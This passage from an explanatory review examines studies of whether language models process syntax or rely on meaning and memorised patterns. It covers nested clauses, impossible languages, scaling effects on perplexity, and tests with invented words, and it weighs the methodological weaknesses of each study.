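Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in finished models, using instructions from a public training collection. When the task was to label a tweet's sentiment and synonyms replaced some of the original words, GPT-4o (2024) scored 69% with patterns it had handled correctly in the original wording and 36% with patterns it had failed. The gap may not come from the shortcut, because a model would be expected to do worse with patterns it had already failed, whatever the reason. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the collection,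 and they didn't test reasoning models.

### When the structure is hard and the meaning is odd

Sentences with nested clauses test whether models take the opposite shortcut and rely on meaning instead of structure. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader could guess who chased whom from knowing about cats and dogs. But knowing about waiters and mailmen would mislead a reader of "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", where the mailman does the seating and the waiter delivers the mail.

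*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from late 2024 or 2025, on 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences were plausible and half implausible. The models answered questions such as "Who seated the waiter?" Their accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six.

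With one or two nested clauses, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. Models that relied on meaning instead of structure would have done worse on the implausible ones. With three nested clauses, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than 9 percentage points at six. The models apparently used the structure until they could no longer follow it, then relied on plausibility.

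But the implausible sentences may have been harder for other reasons. The researchers made them by giving each noun another noun's verbs, producing strings such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". These verbs are rarer than "saw" and "caught" in the plausible version, and it is harder to tell where one ends and the next begins. On questions about the consequences of an action, accuracy was lower for the plausible sentences.

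In a pilot study with 24 volunteers and eight sentences, plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others, but the test was too small to show whether people and models differ. Reasoning versions of the models scored higher, though their written reasoning sometimes still followed the plausible reading instead of the grammatical one.

### Languages that no human speaks

If models prefer structural rules, they should find it harder to learn "impossible languages", whose rules no human language has. Researchers make these by altering ordinary text. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, altered English in several ways:

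- **Even-odd shuffling** puts every second word first and the remaining words after them. "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "the sat the cat on mat".
- **Fixed shuffling** reorders all sentences of the same length in the same arbitrary way.
- **Random shuffling** reorders each sentence differently.
- **Reversal** turns all or part of a sentence back to front.
- **A counting rule** puts the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

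They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts new text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5, as if it were always choosing among five equally likely tokens.

The models learned reversal and the counting rule almost as easily as English. In a closer test, they learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, though less strongly than when it came right after the verb. So transformers can learn a linear rule that no human language uses. If they learn hierarchical rules from English, the text must contribute a good deal, because their design does not force them to learn such rules.

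Later studies disagree about how general the preference for English is. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 models on nine languages and six altered versions of each. In most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible version equally easily, and in some it did clearly better on the impossible version. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that GPT-2 had much more difficulty with reversed English than with English, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found a near tie. However, Wang and Ma ran each condition only once.

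These languages may also be difficult for reasons that have little to do with hierarchy. Words that help to predict each other usually stand close together, and Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 benefits from this. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites 2025 research that found this closeness to be the main reason for the difference between possible and impossible languages. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, while even-odd shuffling separates them. That would explain why reversal is easy to learn, even for a model with no knowledge of phrases.

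### Do larger models rely less on syntax?

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the experiment with larger models and concluded that models rely less on syntax and more on meaning as they grow. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on unaltered English.

| Alteration | GPT-2, 117 million parameters (2019) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion (2024) | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion (2024) | Qwen2.5, 14 billion (2024) |
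|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd shuffling | 30.3% | 17.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffling | 58.3% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffling | 83.9% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Counting rule | 32.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Most of the fall from 30.3% to 10.1% for even-odd shuffling comes from switching to another family of models rather than from model size. Within Qwen2.5, the gap was only about three points smaller for a model 28 times larger. The smallest Qwen2.5 model also had a smaller gap than a Llama 3.2 model with twice as many parameters. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 on about 9 trillion, so the amount of training text could explain that difference.

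All the Llama and Qwen models had been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were given the altered English. They only had to pick up a new order for a language they had already learned, not learn an impossible language from scratch, and they could still have relied on English grammar to do it.

A model that learns a reordering has learned a rule of form. After "the sat the", it can predict "cat" well only if it has learned that the second half of the string fills the gaps in the first half. This rule is linear, and following it takes close attention to word order. Jia and colleagues say that every alteration except random shuffling keeps the full meaning, because a reader who knew the rule could restore the original sentence. By that definition, a model has to learn the new form before it can use the meaning, so success can't show that it relies on meaning instead of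 form.

Random shuffling is the only alteration that keeps the words but removes all information from their order. If larger models relied mainly on meaning, they might cope with it better. Instead, the gap grew from 33.6% to 39.3% within Qwen2.5, and from 88.2% to 91.8% between the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Some of this is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random order, however well it knows English.

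Jia and colleagues say the exception arises because random shuffling destroys meaning, since "The earth revolves around the sun" can become "The sun revolves around the earth". But those two sentences contain the same words and differ only in syntax, so the example shows how much a sentence's meaning depends on its grammar. This counts against the idea that a model could use meaning in place of grammar.

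They also disabled single layers or added noise to them, and found that perplexity changed less in larger models. A larger model has more layers to make up for a damaged one, so this could happen whether or not the model relied on syntax.

### Invented words

Testing models on invented words removes most of the help they could get from meaning and memorised phrases. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) used such words in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* to check whether models process natural and artificial rules in different parts of the network. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten sentences marked as following a rule or not, and the model had to judge another. Some rules came from English, Italian or Japanese. Others depended on counting,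 such as making "doesn't" the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter").

The models judged the natural rules more accurately in English and Italian. The researchers then found the 1% of neurons that mattered most for each rule. Natural rules shared many more of these neurons with one another than with the counting rules. Disabling the neurons for natural rules damaged judgements on those rules most. The same neurons also strongly influenced judgements of sentences made of invented words, so their role doesn't depend on meaning.

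It is less clear that these neurons respond to hierarchy. The researchers made the ungrammatical sentences for natural rules by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject this with a linear rule that no sentence ends in "a". The experiment separates familiar word order from rules that count word positions, but a stricter test would need sentences like "The man who is tall is happy", in which a linear rule gives the wrong answer.

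Other researchers use the wug test, named after a 1958 experiment in which children had to give the plural of "wug", the name of an imaginary creature. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a new version with 30 invented words in each language. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak the language than on how complicated its grammar is. This suggests that the amount of training text matters more than the difficulty of the rules, as one would expect if models build their knowledge from examples.

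However, the researchers made the words by changing the first consonant of real ones. An English example such as "dable", from "table", rhymes with a word whose plural the model knows. The model could write "dables" by analogy with "tables" as easily as by a general rule, so the test can't show whether it has learned the rule.

Irregular verbs can help to distinguish rules from shortcuts, because a learner has to decide how far the irregularity extends. The Spanish verb "poner" (to put) has a "g" in "pongo" (I put) and throughout the present subjunctive ("ponga", "pongas"), but not in "pones" (you put). *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared transformers with 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs. Given two forms of each verb, they had to supply a third. The transformers learned the pattern from real verbs,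 but none extended it to the invented ones the way the speakers did. These were small models built for the experiment, so the result may not hold for a chatbot trained on billions of Spanish sentences.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026), on adjectives such as "asleep". English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child", and they extend this habit to invented adjectives of the same type. The models avoided putting the real adjectives before a noun, but not the invented ones. They handled new words better in another experiment, where they used context to work out what an invented word meant and interpreted it much as people did.

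The pattern-based account predicts this result, since the models followed the habit only for words they had seen. The researchers mention another possibility, that people recognised the invented adjectives as the same type as "asleep" and the models did not. A model that splits words into tokens may not treat the initial "a-" as a separate part of the word. If the models did not recognise the type, the test would not show whether they know where such adjectives can go.
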